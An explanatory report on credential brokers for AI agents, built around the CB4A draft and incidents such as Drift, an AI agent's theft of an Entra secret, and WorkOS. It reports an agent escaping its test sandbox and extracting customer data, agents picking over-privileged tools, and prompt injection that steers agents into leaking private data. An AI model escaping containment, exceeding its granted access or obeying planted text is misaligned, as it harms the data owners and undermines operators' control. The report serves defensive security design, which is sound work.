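# Credential brokers for AI agents: least-privilege grants, audited preconditions, periodic review and revocation

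## What a credential broker does, and the terms needed to follow it

A credential broker is a service that stands between an AI agent and the systems on which the agent acts. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or editing a file, and carries them out through tools. Mail servers, databases and payment systems require proof that a caller may do what it is trying to do, and a credential is the secret or token that such a service accepts as proof. Developers commonly give the agent its own lasting credentials, which outlive the task and accumulate as the agent gains services. Whoever takes over the agent gets all of them. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) addresses this problem. With a broker, the agent keeps no lasting credential and requests access each time. The broker checks the request, records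 it, and then either issues a narrow credential that expires within seconds or minutes or makes the call itself.

The CB4A draft develops this idea in detail, but it is one person's proposal. Kenneth Hartman, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sent it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, as an individual submission in March 2026. The draft expires on 30 September 2026.

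### One refund, with a key and with a broker

A shop runs a support agent that reads orders and may refund up to $100 per order. A customer writes that a lamp arrived cracked and asks for $40 back on order 4417.

Suppose first that the agent has a permanent API key, a long string that the payment service accepts until somebody cancels it. A developer pasted the key into the agent's configuration when the agent went live. The agent reads the complaint, decides on a refund, and sends the order number, the amount and the key to the payment service, which checks the key and pays. This key allows any refund the shop itself could make, so the $100 limit appears only in the agent's instructions. If the model misreads the limit, or somebody persuades the model to ignore it, the service will pay a $4,000 refund.

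Now the shop moves the key into a broker, where the agent cannot reach it. The same refund takes five steps:

1. The agent asks. It sends the broker a structured request: refund, order 4417, $40.
2. The broker checks. It establishes which agent is calling and compares the request with that agent's grant, the standing rule that lets it read orders and refund up to $100.
3. The broker records the request and its decision in a log that the agent cannot alter.
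4. The broker issues a token for a $40 refund on order 4417, valid for 60 seconds.
5. The agent acts. It sends the refund call with the token, and a minute later the token is worthless.

The limit is now part of the grant, so nothing in a customer's message can change it, and a request for $4,000 fails the check. The check and the log entry are preconditions, which are things the broker must establish before it permits an action. The broker also needs to check and log the order lookup that came before the refund, because reading a customer's address is an actuation, which is any agent action that changes or reads something outside the model.

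Step four assumes that the payment service supports tokens limited to one order and one amount, and not every service does. Where it doesn't, the broker can keep the key, make the call itself and return the result. This adds a network hop, and the broker must be able to parse the service's requests.

### What a token proves

The API key and the one-minute token share a weakness if the service treats both as bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same way as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The client sends the token in a header of its web request and the server accepts it, so a thief who copies the token from a log file can do whatever the agent could do with it. A thief can use the API key until somebody notices, but can use the one-minute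 token for less than a minute and only to issue one $40 refund.

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may use an account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who lets a printing service fetch her stored photos without telling it her password. Under the older practice, she would have given the service her password, which it would have had to store and which would have given it access to far more than the photos. She could have revoked that access only by changing the password, which would also have cut off every other service that used it. A shop whose support agent, warehouse script and accounts export all use one payment key has the same problems.

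A token's scope is the named set of operations it permits. In OAuth, it is a list of words such as `orders:read refunds:create`. The server that issues the token defines the words, and no central registry fixes what they mean. If the agent sends a refund call with a token that has only `orders:read`, the service should refuse it with an `insufficient_scope` error. A scope can express only the limits the service has defined, so if the payment service has no scope that includes an amount, the broker has to enforce the $100 ceiling itself.

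Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may take a particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates the two because they fail differently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. In the shop, the broker can verify that the support agent is calling and still have no information about whether the lamp was cracked. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, adds that a service also needs to establish on whose behalf the agent is acting and whether the permission is currently valid.

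### Least privilege and complete mediation

The principles behind credential brokers are fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), written for shared mainframes, lists eight design principles in its opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, and two of them matter most for a broker.

Least privilege means that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The job here is to refund $40 on order 4417, but the API key permits any refund on any order. Closing that gap means a mistake loses less money. It also helps auditors, as Saltzer and Schroeder recognized. If money goes missing, the shop has to examine only the programs that could have moved it, and keeping the key in three configuration files makes that list longer.

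Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". The payment service in the first version checked every call, but only for a valid key, and that key granted far too much authority. The broker adds a check on each refund. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that gains speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, and that remembered results must be updated when authority changes. A token is a remembered result, so if the shop suspends the agent ten seconds after the broker issues a 60-second token, the token will keep working for another fifty seconds unless the payment service checks whether the agent still has authority.

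A third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, explains why a grant states what an agent may do rather than what it may not do. Somebody will forget an entry either way. A forgotten permission is noticed at once because the agent is refused and someone complains, but a forgotten prohibition lets the action through, and nobody may notice for years.

### The confused deputy

Narrow credentials do not help if the agent uses its proper authority for the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the incident that gave this problem its name. Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff had licensed it to write files there. The same directory held the billing file. Users could choose where the compiler sent its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating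 system allowed the write because the compiler had that licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to write to that file and never touched it. The compiler had authority from both the user and its own licence, but it could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Hardy considered the obvious patches and found them inadequate. Refusing every name in the system directory breaks some legitimate jobs, and refusing the billing file by name leaves the other sensitive files exposed.

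The refund agent is in the compiler's position because it uses the shop's authority to act on customers' requests. Suppose the customer with the cracked lamp also mentions order 5120, which belongs to a stranger, and asks for its value as store credit on his own account. He cannot issue refunds himself, but the agent can. If it grants his request, the payment service receives a valid credential and a call that looks reasonable.

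Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both names an object and authorises its use, so that a program cannot use one party's authority on a target chosen by another. A token good only for order 4417 is somewhat like a capability, but it protects the stranger only if something other than the model sets the order number. If the agent fills in the number and the broker checks only the amount, the agent can get a token for order 5120 just as easily. The shop's chat software, which has the customer's login, would have to send the broker the identity of the customer whose orders a token may cover.

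### Assuming that an attacker controls the model

A customer can also hide the request through prompt injection, which means planting text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the CV for interview. In the shop, a customer could put such a line in the gift note on an order.

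The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers can stop by keeping commands and data in separate channels. Language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and current defences try to add one, according to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The agency prefers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quoted the agency's view that the attack may never be fully mitigated. The NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

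Designers of brokers therefore assume the worst case, in which an attacker writes every request the agent sends. Nearly everyone who writes to the agent has a legitimate request, but designing for the worst case means the broker's protection does not depend on how the model behaves. The CB4A draft requires the broker to log the written justification in each request but not to weigh it when deciding, because an attacker would write a convincing one. The draft also calls for network rules that block direct calls to the services, since a compromised agent will try to bypass the broker.

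*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a preprint that grew out of a training course on AI safety, says the approach is appealing because nobody can misuse a credential that the agent never received, however clever the agent is. But an agent needs some credentials to do anything useful, and an attacker who controls it can misuse those. An attacker in full control of the refund agent could still get a hundred refunds of $100 each, or $10,000 in all, and each would pass the check unless the grant also limits the total. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of such limits as one of the two main gaps in current designs.

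Hartman gives four reasons why agents need different treatment from ordinary services. Agents decide which interfaces to call, whereas a conventional service makes the calls its programmer wrote. They can be compromised in new ways, such as prompt injection. Their needs are unpredictable, and may include write access to a chat channel for one task and administrator rights over a code repository for the next. They also act for users who are not there to confirm each action. Unpredictable needs are hardly a concern for the shop's refund agent, which does the same two things all day, so a fixed narrow grant would suit it well. They matter more for coding agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a coding agent whose broad GitHub token covers all of its user's repositories. The agent has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes. The attack in that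 paper's example would have failed if the token had been read-only and limited to one repository, but the user's next task was to repair a failing build, which requires write access.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares agents with service accounts, the accounts that organisations create for programs. Service accounts already tend to have long-lived credentials buried in configuration and permissions that nobody reviews. According to the paper, agents are worse because they choose their actions at run time from inputs their developers never saw, and they can pass work to other agents.

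### A grant is not a credential

The token that paid for the lamp lasted 60 seconds. The grant that let the broker issue it may last for years. A grant is the standing rule that fixes which credentials the broker may issue to an agent, for what and until when, and it stays in force after every token issued under it has expired. OAuth has long had a similar arrangement. An access token may expire after an hour, but the client can also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one runs out. (OAuth's own "authorization grant" is something else, a credential that the client trades for an access token.)

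Vendors and researchers often describe the goal as zero standing privilege, meaning that no administrative credential exists until an active task requires one. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), another broker design, starts from this idea and ties each credential to a signed description of a single transaction. The refund agent does well by this measure, since it holds no credential at three in the morning, when there are no customers. But if it asks for a $100 refund then, the broker will issue the token because the grant allows it. The agent therefore has standing access, which is access that remains available between tasks, either as a stored credential or as a grant that the broker will honour on demand.

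Short-lived credentials limit an attacker who copies a token more than one who steers the agent, a difference that even a broker's designer can overlook. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that reads cloud metrics, queries a database, opens tickets and posts to a chat channel. Hartman argues that, with a broker, an attacker who takes over the agent halfway through has one read-only token for under a minute and cannot move on to the database, because the database credential does not exist yet. This is true if the attacker copies the token and leaves. But an attacker who steers the agent can have it request the database credential next, and the grant covers that request because querying the database is part of the agent's job. The draft also provides for comparison with past behaviour and human approval of riskier requests, either of which might catch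 the attempt, but the one-minute lifetime will not.

Withdrawing access is harder for the same reason. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), cancelling the token that started a piece of work may close only one route to access, because that token may already have been used to create another token or start a job that no longer checks it. Cancelling a token also leaves the grant in place. If the shop replaces its support agent in March and nobody deletes the old grant, any program that can still present the old agent's identity can get a new token, even though no key was left behind and the last token expired a minute after the last refund.

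## How unused and excess access builds up, and the harm it has done

When the shop switched off its old support agent, the agent's grant stayed in place. Nobody had decided to keep it, but nothing stopped working. Excess access often starts this way. Somebody allows something for a good reason, the reason lapses, and nothing prompts anyone to take the permission back, because an agent with a permission it no longer needs works just as it did before.

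### How access builds up

Some of the excess is there on the first day, because a broad token is the easiest kind to set up. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* finds that the coding agent with the broad GitHub token needs only two of its 40 or so tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the identity security vendor Token Security, says that a hard-coded key (one written straight into the configuration) is still the fastest way to get a demonstration working. The person connecting the agent is often a business user who knows about passwords and API keys but doesn't understand OAuth.

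Agents gain more permissions later, one task at a time. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty heater in December and raises the agent's refund limit from $100 to $300 to handle the returns. By February the returns have stopped, but the limit is still $300. Lowering it takes effort and has no visible benefit, and someone would have to raise it again for the next recall. People also ask for too much access in the first place to save effort. If every small extension needs approval, users are likely to approve a large one so they can get on with their work, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*.

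Adding a service can also make an agent's existing permissions more useful to an attacker. The shop's agent reads messages from strangers and can look up customers' addresses. If the shop then lets it send email, an attacker could send a message that makes the agent email those addresses back. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate with the outside the "lethal trifecta". Each of the three permissions is easy to justify, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will approve them all.

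Material Security, which sells a tool for policing app connections, wrote in an article for The Hacker News that the access an employee gives an app through OAuth doesn't end when the employee leaves or when a password changes. (The article calls these connections "OAuth grants", but they aren't grants in the broker's sense.) The woman with the printing service can use OAuth to cut off that one service, but changing her password no longer does so. A refresh token with no end date can keep such access working for years after the project that needed it has finished.

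Organisations replace their keys periodically, and especially after a break-in, but they can replace only the keys they know about. In 2026 an attacker allegedly compromised 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories and planted malware in them, using secrets that had been stolen from the company's automated GitHub jobs about a month earlier and never replaced. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) attributes this account to the security firm Cloudsmith and the malware analysis site OpenSourceMalware.

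Even a known key can be hard to remove. In Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it, to avoid causing an outage. If the only person who knew has left, the safest choice for whoever inherits the key is to leave it in place, even though that is bad for the company.

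### What the measurements cover

Token Security reports that nobody had used 65.4% of agentic chatbots (chatbots that can act through tools) since their creation, yet their credentials still worked. The interview in Help Net Security doesn't include the sample size, the method or the chatbots' ages. A chatbot built last week and not yet launched would count the same as one forgotten a year ago, so the share of abandoned chatbots is probably lower than 65.4%, by an unknown amount.

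The company also reports that 51% of these chatbots' external actions use hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. This figure seems to count all configured actions, whether or not a chatbot ever carries them out. It also doesn't measure how much access each credential grants, and a hard-coded credential can be quite narrow.

In a Material Security survey of security leaders, 80% called unmanaged OAuth connections a critical or significant risk. The survey also found that 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor these connections at scale, and 33% relied on manual work such as spreadsheets. The Hacker News article reporting the results omits the number of respondents and ends with an offer to demonstrate Material Security's product. These results don't show how many connections are unused or too broad.

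GitGuardian's figure also comes from a vendor, but it is based on a direct test. In January 2026 the company retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, although their owners had good reason to cancel them. GitGuardian says it has sent nearly 12 million emails to developers who leaked secrets, so ignorance of the leak can't explain every case. The company counted 28.65 million new hard-coded secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, 34% more than in 2024.

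*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites two older figures, which concern cloud accounts and automation in general and predate the present generation of agents. The first is that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held across several cloud services. It comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, and Joy Chik of Microsoft publicised it in March 2023 in a blog post announcing new features of Entra, the company's identity product. It is also a vendor figure, and it needs careful reading because an unused permission isn't always an excess one. An administrator may need the permission to restore a backup only once in five years, for example. A plain count also gives the permission to list files the same weight as the permission to delete them.

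Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues reported at the USENIX Security conference in 2022 that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test new code. Since the fault is nearly universal, the likely cause is a default setting that hardly anyone changed. I expect that to be far easier to fix than separate mistakes in each workflow.

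People rarely use their excess permissions, which is one reason nobody notices the excess, but agents may well use theirs. In 2026, Kaiyue Yang and colleagues tested 11 agents on 544 scenarios in which a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. So even if the 1% figure is right for people and conventional programs, an agent with the same permissions may use some of the other 99%.

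### Salesloft Drift: one supplier with tokens for hundreds of customers

Customers of Drift, Salesloft's sales engagement platform, connected it to Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. Drift held OAuth refresh tokens for those connections. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to get into the Salesforce environments of more than 700 organisations, including Cloudflare and PagerDuty.

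According to Material Security's article in The Hacker News, the attacker obtained valid refresh tokens and presented them to Salesforce, which accepted them as if they came from Drift. This required no login, so multi-factor authentication, the extra code or prompt that protects a login, was never triggered. The attacker then exported data in bulk and searched it for more credentials, including passwords, access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers who had only meant to connect a sales tool to their sales records could therefore have access keys to quite different systems stolen.

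The tokens' scope was wide enough for bulk export. The article describes tokens of this kind as having no expiry date, so their age, which it doesn't give, hardly mattered. Controls at the edge of the customers' networks did not help, because both the app and its tokens were legitimate. Vetting Drift more carefully at installation would have found nothing wrong with it.

Which control would have worked depends partly on how the attacker got the tokens. Sender-constrained tokens work only with a private key held by the program that received them, so they would have been useless to an attacker who copied only the tokens. But an attacker inside Drift's own systems might also have found the private keys, or used them where they were. Material Security says the tokens "likely" came from earlier phishing but offers no evidence, so its account can't settle how the attacker got them.

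Other controls would have helped in either case. Limiting Salesforce permissions to the records Drift needed would have reduced what each token could export, and a cap on volume would have slowed the export. Customers who kept passwords out of their sales records would have had fewer to replace afterwards. Material Security recommends continuously monitoring what each app does with its access. It sells that kind of monitoring, but its argument is reasonable, because a sudden bulk export shows up in an app's behaviour but not in its list of permissions.

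Drift's requests would not have passed through a customer's credential broker, because Drift held the tokens and called Salesforce directly. A broker protects only the credentials it holds, and a company that puts all its own agents behind one may still have dozens of suppliers with their own refresh tokens.

Something similar happened in October 2026 to ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. Attackers stole the credentials of its cloud applications and tried them at the Microsoft 365 tenants (each organisation's separate area within the service) of more than 2,250 customers. *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, in Tom's Hardware, says the number of tenants compromised is uncertain. Huntress, a security firm, saw sign-in activity at almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins at more than 300 of them. In one tenant,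 an application gave itself the top administrator role, and the intruders added new secrets that would expire in 2028. Cancelling the stolen credential would have left those secrets in place.

### The Entra client secret: five minutes from search to theft

On 5 November 2026 Microsoft published a report on attackers who use AI agents to look for leaked secrets, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026). In one case, an agent searched public GitHub repositories and found a client secret, in effect an application's password. The agent used it to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, as a service principal, the identity under which an application acts. It then turned to Azure Key Vault, where companies store keys and other secrets.

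A batch of the agent's requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version without help, according to GitGuardian in Help Net Security. The first theft of data came five minutes after the GitHub search began. Infobae notes that this was a single observed case, not an average.

Accounts differ on which tool was used, but the defence is the same either way. GitGuardian says the case was part of a campaign built on ARTEX, an open-source program that uses language-model agents to carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system). According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft attributed the case to agentic software in general and did not name ARTEX.

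None of these accounts gives the secret's age, and the only detail they give about its scope is that the application could read from the vault. That access made the secret more dangerous, because a secret that opens a vault exposes whatever the secrets inside it open, rather than a single database. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that agents in the wider run of attacks took vault secrets, storage keys and keys for AI services.

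Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any control slowed the agent down. Signing in with a valid secret doesn't trigger alarms that look for failed logins. Removing the secret from the code would not have been enough, because Git, which stores the code, keeps every earlier version. GitGuardian tested this with a build of ARTEX that had no special tool for finding secrets, planting nine credentials in a simulated repository, some of them in old versions and on side branches. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, and it began searching within 6 to 13 seconds even when its instructions didn't mention credentials. One was a key that a developer had added in one change and deleted in the next. The model refused to use what it found, so the experiment shows how easily an agent can find credentials, but not whether it could carry out the rest of the attack.

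Cancelling the secret before the agent found it would have prevented the theft. After that, somebody would have had to notice and cancel it within five minutes, which a company that replaces keys in a weekly maintenance window can't do. Microsoft prefers to avoid the secret altogether by using a managed identity, where the cloud platform confirms the application's identity and developers have nothing to store in their code. A narrower role would also have helped if the application didn't need to read the vault.

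A broker would have helped only if the application had a way to identify itself that was harder to leak than a client secret. If the company had moved all its keys into a broker but given the application a permanent password for it, a developer could have published that password by accident just as easily. The agent that found it could then have asked the broker for everything the application's grant allowed.

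Forgotten credentials also turn up in attacks unrelated to GitHub. Proofpoint, a security company, tracked a password-guessing campaign in the summer of 2026 that targeted more than 5,700 accounts at 28 Microsoft 365 tenants and got into seven accounts. According to The Hacker News, all seven were unmanaged service or functional accounts rather than individual employees' accounts. Seven is a small number, but it would be an odd coincidence if they were all of this type by chance. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions, with little detail, an intrusion that began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it.

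An intruder's permissions determine what they can do after getting in. Over about 18 hours in June 2026, an attacker used compromised service principals in one company's Azure environment to delete storage accounts, databases, key vaults and the locks that protect recovery data. In the Entra case, the vault's secrets were exposed, but no other damage to the vault has been reported.

### WorkOS: damage without an attacker

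An agent can also cause a breach that nobody intended. WorkOS, which provides a platform for software developers, confirmed in early November 2026 that an AI agent had broken into an internal application used by its sales and marketing teams. The agent belonged to an outside security researcher who was using ARTEX to run benchmark tests, and it escaped the isolated environment where the tests were supposed to take place. WorkOS described the agent's contact with its systems as unintended, according to Help Net Security.

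The application ran on an older platform, and WorkOS had not yet moved it to one with better protection. Its programming interface was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential that developers were meant to use only on their own machines. This is a plain example of accumulated access, because a convenience for testing still worked on a live system. In Help Net Security's account, WorkOS doesn't say how old the credential was. The credential's scope was wide enough for the agent to extract customer data in bulk, even though the benchmark required no access to WorkOS.

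WorkOS's own controls did little to limit the damage. Nothing capped the volume of data, the monitoring raised no alarm, and the company acknowledged that it detected the requests late. The researcher limited the damage by coming forward, deleting the data and not passing it on. WorkOS has since cut off internet access to its internally developed tools and replaced the credentials of connected services.

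Either refusing the development credential on the live system or keeping the application off the internet would probably have been enough. The researcher's side lacked an effective network barrier. A broker that supplied the researcher's agent with credentials would not have helped by itself, because the agent got in with a credential that no broker had issued. This is why Hartman's draft includes network rules that block an agent's direct calls to services. Without them, a narrow grant limits only what the agent can do through the broker.

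### Theft, manipulation and error need different remedies

A thief who has a credential can use it without going through the agent, so the model's training, instructions and resistance to planted text offer no protection. This happened in both Drift and the Entra case. The remedies are to keep the credential out of code, make it expire quickly, tie it to a private key, and cancel it when it leaks.

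Credential expiry and checks on the machine and key don't stop an attacker who manipulates the agent, because the agent will fetch a fresh credential and use it from the right machine with the right key. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company, reported that a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. The attacker didn't need to steal a token, because the agent's own token covered both the public and the private repositories. The remedy is to separate access to the two, so that an agent reading strangers' text can't also read private code and publish it.

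Separating permissions isn't always possible. Apelblat gives a hypothetical case that resembles the refund on the stranger's order, except that two agents share the work. Someone files a support ticket requesting a password reset on an administrator's account and includes the account number. One agent reads the ticket and passes the number to another, which can reset anyone's password because that is its job. Neither agent checks whether the requester has any right to the account, so something outside the models has to check, as with the refund. Monitoring is a weak substitute here, because the security team would see a series of valid operations by a trusted identity.

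Errors differ from both in that a better model may help. An agent that reads its instructions more accurately will make fewer mistakes, though that won't help against a stolen token. I also doubt that simple barriers are enough for an agent with a harmless goal. The agent in the Entra case treated an error message as a technical problem and solved it in half a minute, and a harmless agent may treat a refusal the same way. The researcher's agent left its test environment without anybody telling it to attack WorkOS.

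The limits on an erring agent therefore have to hold even if it keeps trying, and they have to cover the total as well as each action. Suppose the shop's agent misreads the heater recall and starts refunding everyone who bought a heater, including customers whose heaters work. Each refund is under $300, for a genuine customer and a genuine order, and the token is a minute old. Either a daily ceiling on refunds or a rule that a person must check the first ten refunds of any new kind would stop it, provided the agent can't reach the payment service some other way.

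## How a broker turns an agent's request into a credential

The CB4A draft starts by giving the agent a way to identify itself without a stored secret, because a leaked password would open a broker as easily as it opened the vault in the Entra case. Hartman takes this part from SPIFFE, a standard for giving identities to running programs, and SPIRE, the software that implements it.

The CB4A draft has expired. In late August the IETF's page for it still showed only the first version, though a later one may have appeared. Sweeney has a separate draft on credential delegation, valid until 29 January 2027, which also keeps OAuth tokens away from agents, by combining existing mechanisms. CB4A is still useful to follow in detail because it covers each step from identity to expiry and lists ways each step can fail.

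### From identity to a one-minute token

When the shop starts its support agent, SPIRE checks the machine and then the process itself. If both pass, SPIRE gives the agent a workload identity, a cryptographic identity for a running program. It is a certificate or a signed token that lasts an hour by default and names the user and the session. The agent can't renew it and has to pass the checks again to get another. An agent steered by a planted instruction still passes them, since it is the right process on the right machine.

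Now the customer writes about the cracked lamp. The agent fills in a structured request, which the draft calls a Task Request Envelope. For this refund it might look like this:

```json
{
  "envelope_version": "1.0",
  "agent_svid": "spiffe://shop.example/agent/support/s-207",
  "request_id": "<unique ID>",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T14:03:07Z",
  "target": {
    "service": "payments",
    "action": "refund.create",
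    "resource": "order/4417",
    "scope": ["refunds:create"],
    "amount_usd": 40
  },
  "justification": {
    "task_id": "ticket-8812",
    "description": "Lamp arrived cracked"
  },
  "ttl_seconds": 60,
  "signature": "<signed hash of the envelope>"
}
```

The `amount_usd` field is an addition. The draft's example is a message to a chat channel, so it has fields for a service, an action, a resource and a scope, but not for an amount of money.

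The agent signs a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the envelope with the key tied to its identity. The broker can then tell which agent sent the request and whether anybody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't prove that the contents are true, because it is still valid if a customer has talked the agent into writing order 5120.

The envelope goes to the policy decision point, the part of the broker that decides on requests. It travels over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends present certificates. The policy decision point verifies the agent's identity, looks for a rule that covers this service, action and scope, and compares the request with the agent's past behaviour. It can approve the request in full or in part, refuse it, or send it to a person. If the agent had also requested `orders:read`, the policy decision point could approve only the refund.

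The draft requires the broker to parse the envelope's contents into typed fields before applying any rules to them, and it bans building rules by joining strings of text. Otherwise an attacker could put a fragment of policy code in an order number and get the broker to run it.

The draft makes the policy decision point stateless, meaning that it stores nothing between requests, so it can't enforce a daily ceiling on refunds by itself. It receives the agent's access history as an input, and the shop would have to supply a running total of the day's refunds in the same way.

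Once the policy decision point approves the request, it signs a decision stating the credential's exact scope and lifetime and sends it to the credential delivery point, which issues credentials. The credential delivery point fetches the shop's payment key from a vault, an encrypted store that the agent has no network route to. It uses the key to obtain a 60-second token, wipes the key from memory and gives the token to the agent. The agent uses the token to make the refund call. The token expires after 60 seconds, and nobody can extend it.

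The next refund needs a new envelope. Under the draft, the agent must also pass the identity checks again when a token expires, even though its identity lasts an hour. A support agent making a refund every few minutes would hardly ever use the rest of that hour.

### Why the deciding part holds no keys

The policy decision point processes text from the agent, and the designers assume that an attacker may be writing that text. For this reason, it stores no payment keys. Somebody who breaks into it finds rules and access histories, but nothing that the payment service would accept. The credential delivery point, which does handle keys, accepts only signed decisions and doesn't evaluate requests itself.

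The split protects less than Hartman's summary, "compromise of one does not yield the other", suggests. An attacker who controls the policy decision point can sign an approval for a $4,000 refund, and the credential delivery point will issue the token because it requires only a signed approval. The attacker doesn't get the payment key, though. Once the shop regains control of the policy decision point, the false approvals stop and the shop can keep its key. Until then, only a cap set at the payment service would limit the losses.

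The agent's justification, such as "Lamp arrived cracked", goes into the log, but the policy decision point doesn't use it because an attacker may have written it. The rules therefore treat a refund for a broken lamp the same as an unjustified one. The text may still help investigators after an incident by showing what the agent thought its task was.

The draft doesn't always follow this rule. It says the justification is used only to reconstruct incidents, but human approvers see it on their screen next to the agent's identity and the requested scope. An attacker's wording can therefore sway the person who handles the riskier requests, even though it can't sway the policy engine. The draft rates the remaining risk from manipulated justifications as none, which seems wrong while approvers are reading them. The screen could show facts from the shop's own systems, such as the order's value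 and any earlier refunds on it, and mark the agent's explanation as unverified.

### Making the call, minting a token or lending the key

The refund above relies on a payment service that can issue short-lived tokens. For services that can't, Hartman describes two other ways to deliver access. The broker can make the call itself, or it can lend the agent the real key and revoke it afterwards.

| | Broker makes the call | Broker mints a short-lived token | Broker lends the lasting key |
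|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A session token for the broker | A real token, for seconds or minutes | The real key, until somebody revokes it |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One request to obtain the token | None on the call itself |
| Compatible services | Any whose requests the broker can parse | Those that support short-lived tokens | Any that accept a key |
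| Damage if stolen | Only what the broker will still pass on | Limited by the token's scope and lifetime | Everything the key allows, until revoked |

The draft recommends minting. The agent calls the service directly, so the broker doesn't slow down every request, and the large cloud platforms already issue tokens of this kind. The draft also lists the lack of a single point of failure as an advantage, but that holds only for tokens already issued. If the credential delivery point stops working, the broker can't issue new tokens, and an agent using 60-second tokens stops working within a minute.

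Lending the key is the weakest choice, and the draft discourages it for anything new. Other programs in the shop use the same payment key, and revoking it after each refund would cut them off too, so the broker would need a separate key for every loan. If the service can create and delete keys on demand, the shop already has something close to short-lived tokens. If the revocation fails, the agent keeps a working key indefinitely.

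For payments, the choice between giving the agent a token and making the call through the broker depends on how narrow the service's tokens can be. A token limited to $40 on order 4417 is safe to hand over. If the narrowest available token permits any refund, it is better to make the call through the broker despite the delay, because the broker can check the amount in each call and refuse the wrong ones. It can also filter the replies, such as by removing a customer's address that the agent doesn't need.

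### Tokens that work only with a private key

Malware on the agent's machine could copy even a one-minute token from memory and use it elsewhere. Sender-constrained tokens, which might have helped in the Drift case, prevent this.

Hartman uses a method called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). Before asking for the token, the agent creates a new public and private key pair and gives the public key to the credential delivery point, which ties the token to that public key. With each call, the agent sends the token and a short proof signed with the private key. The service checks the proof against the public key. A thief who has only the token can't produce a valid proof, and the private key never travels over the network.

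Mutual TLS can also bind a token to an agent, using a certificate. The token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection that the agent opened with that certificate. CB4A uses mutual TLS between the agent and the broker, but DPoP for calls to outside services.

Neither method stops malware that copies the private key along with the token, or an attacker who steers the agent. The service also has to check the proof, because a payment service that ignores it will accept a stolen token from anyone. For services that don't support DPoP, the draft has the broker check the proof and call the service itself.

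The draft is inconsistent about whether sender-constrained tokens are required. Its security section says brokers MUST use them to prevent replay, but its feature list for a minimum deployment omits them and adds them only at the second of three levels. A company could therefore install what the draft describes as a complete basic broker and still issue bearer tokens.

### What the Model Context Protocol leaves to the deployer

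Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools, such as "look up an order", and the agent's software connects to it as a client. The protocol's first version had no authentication requirements for remote servers.

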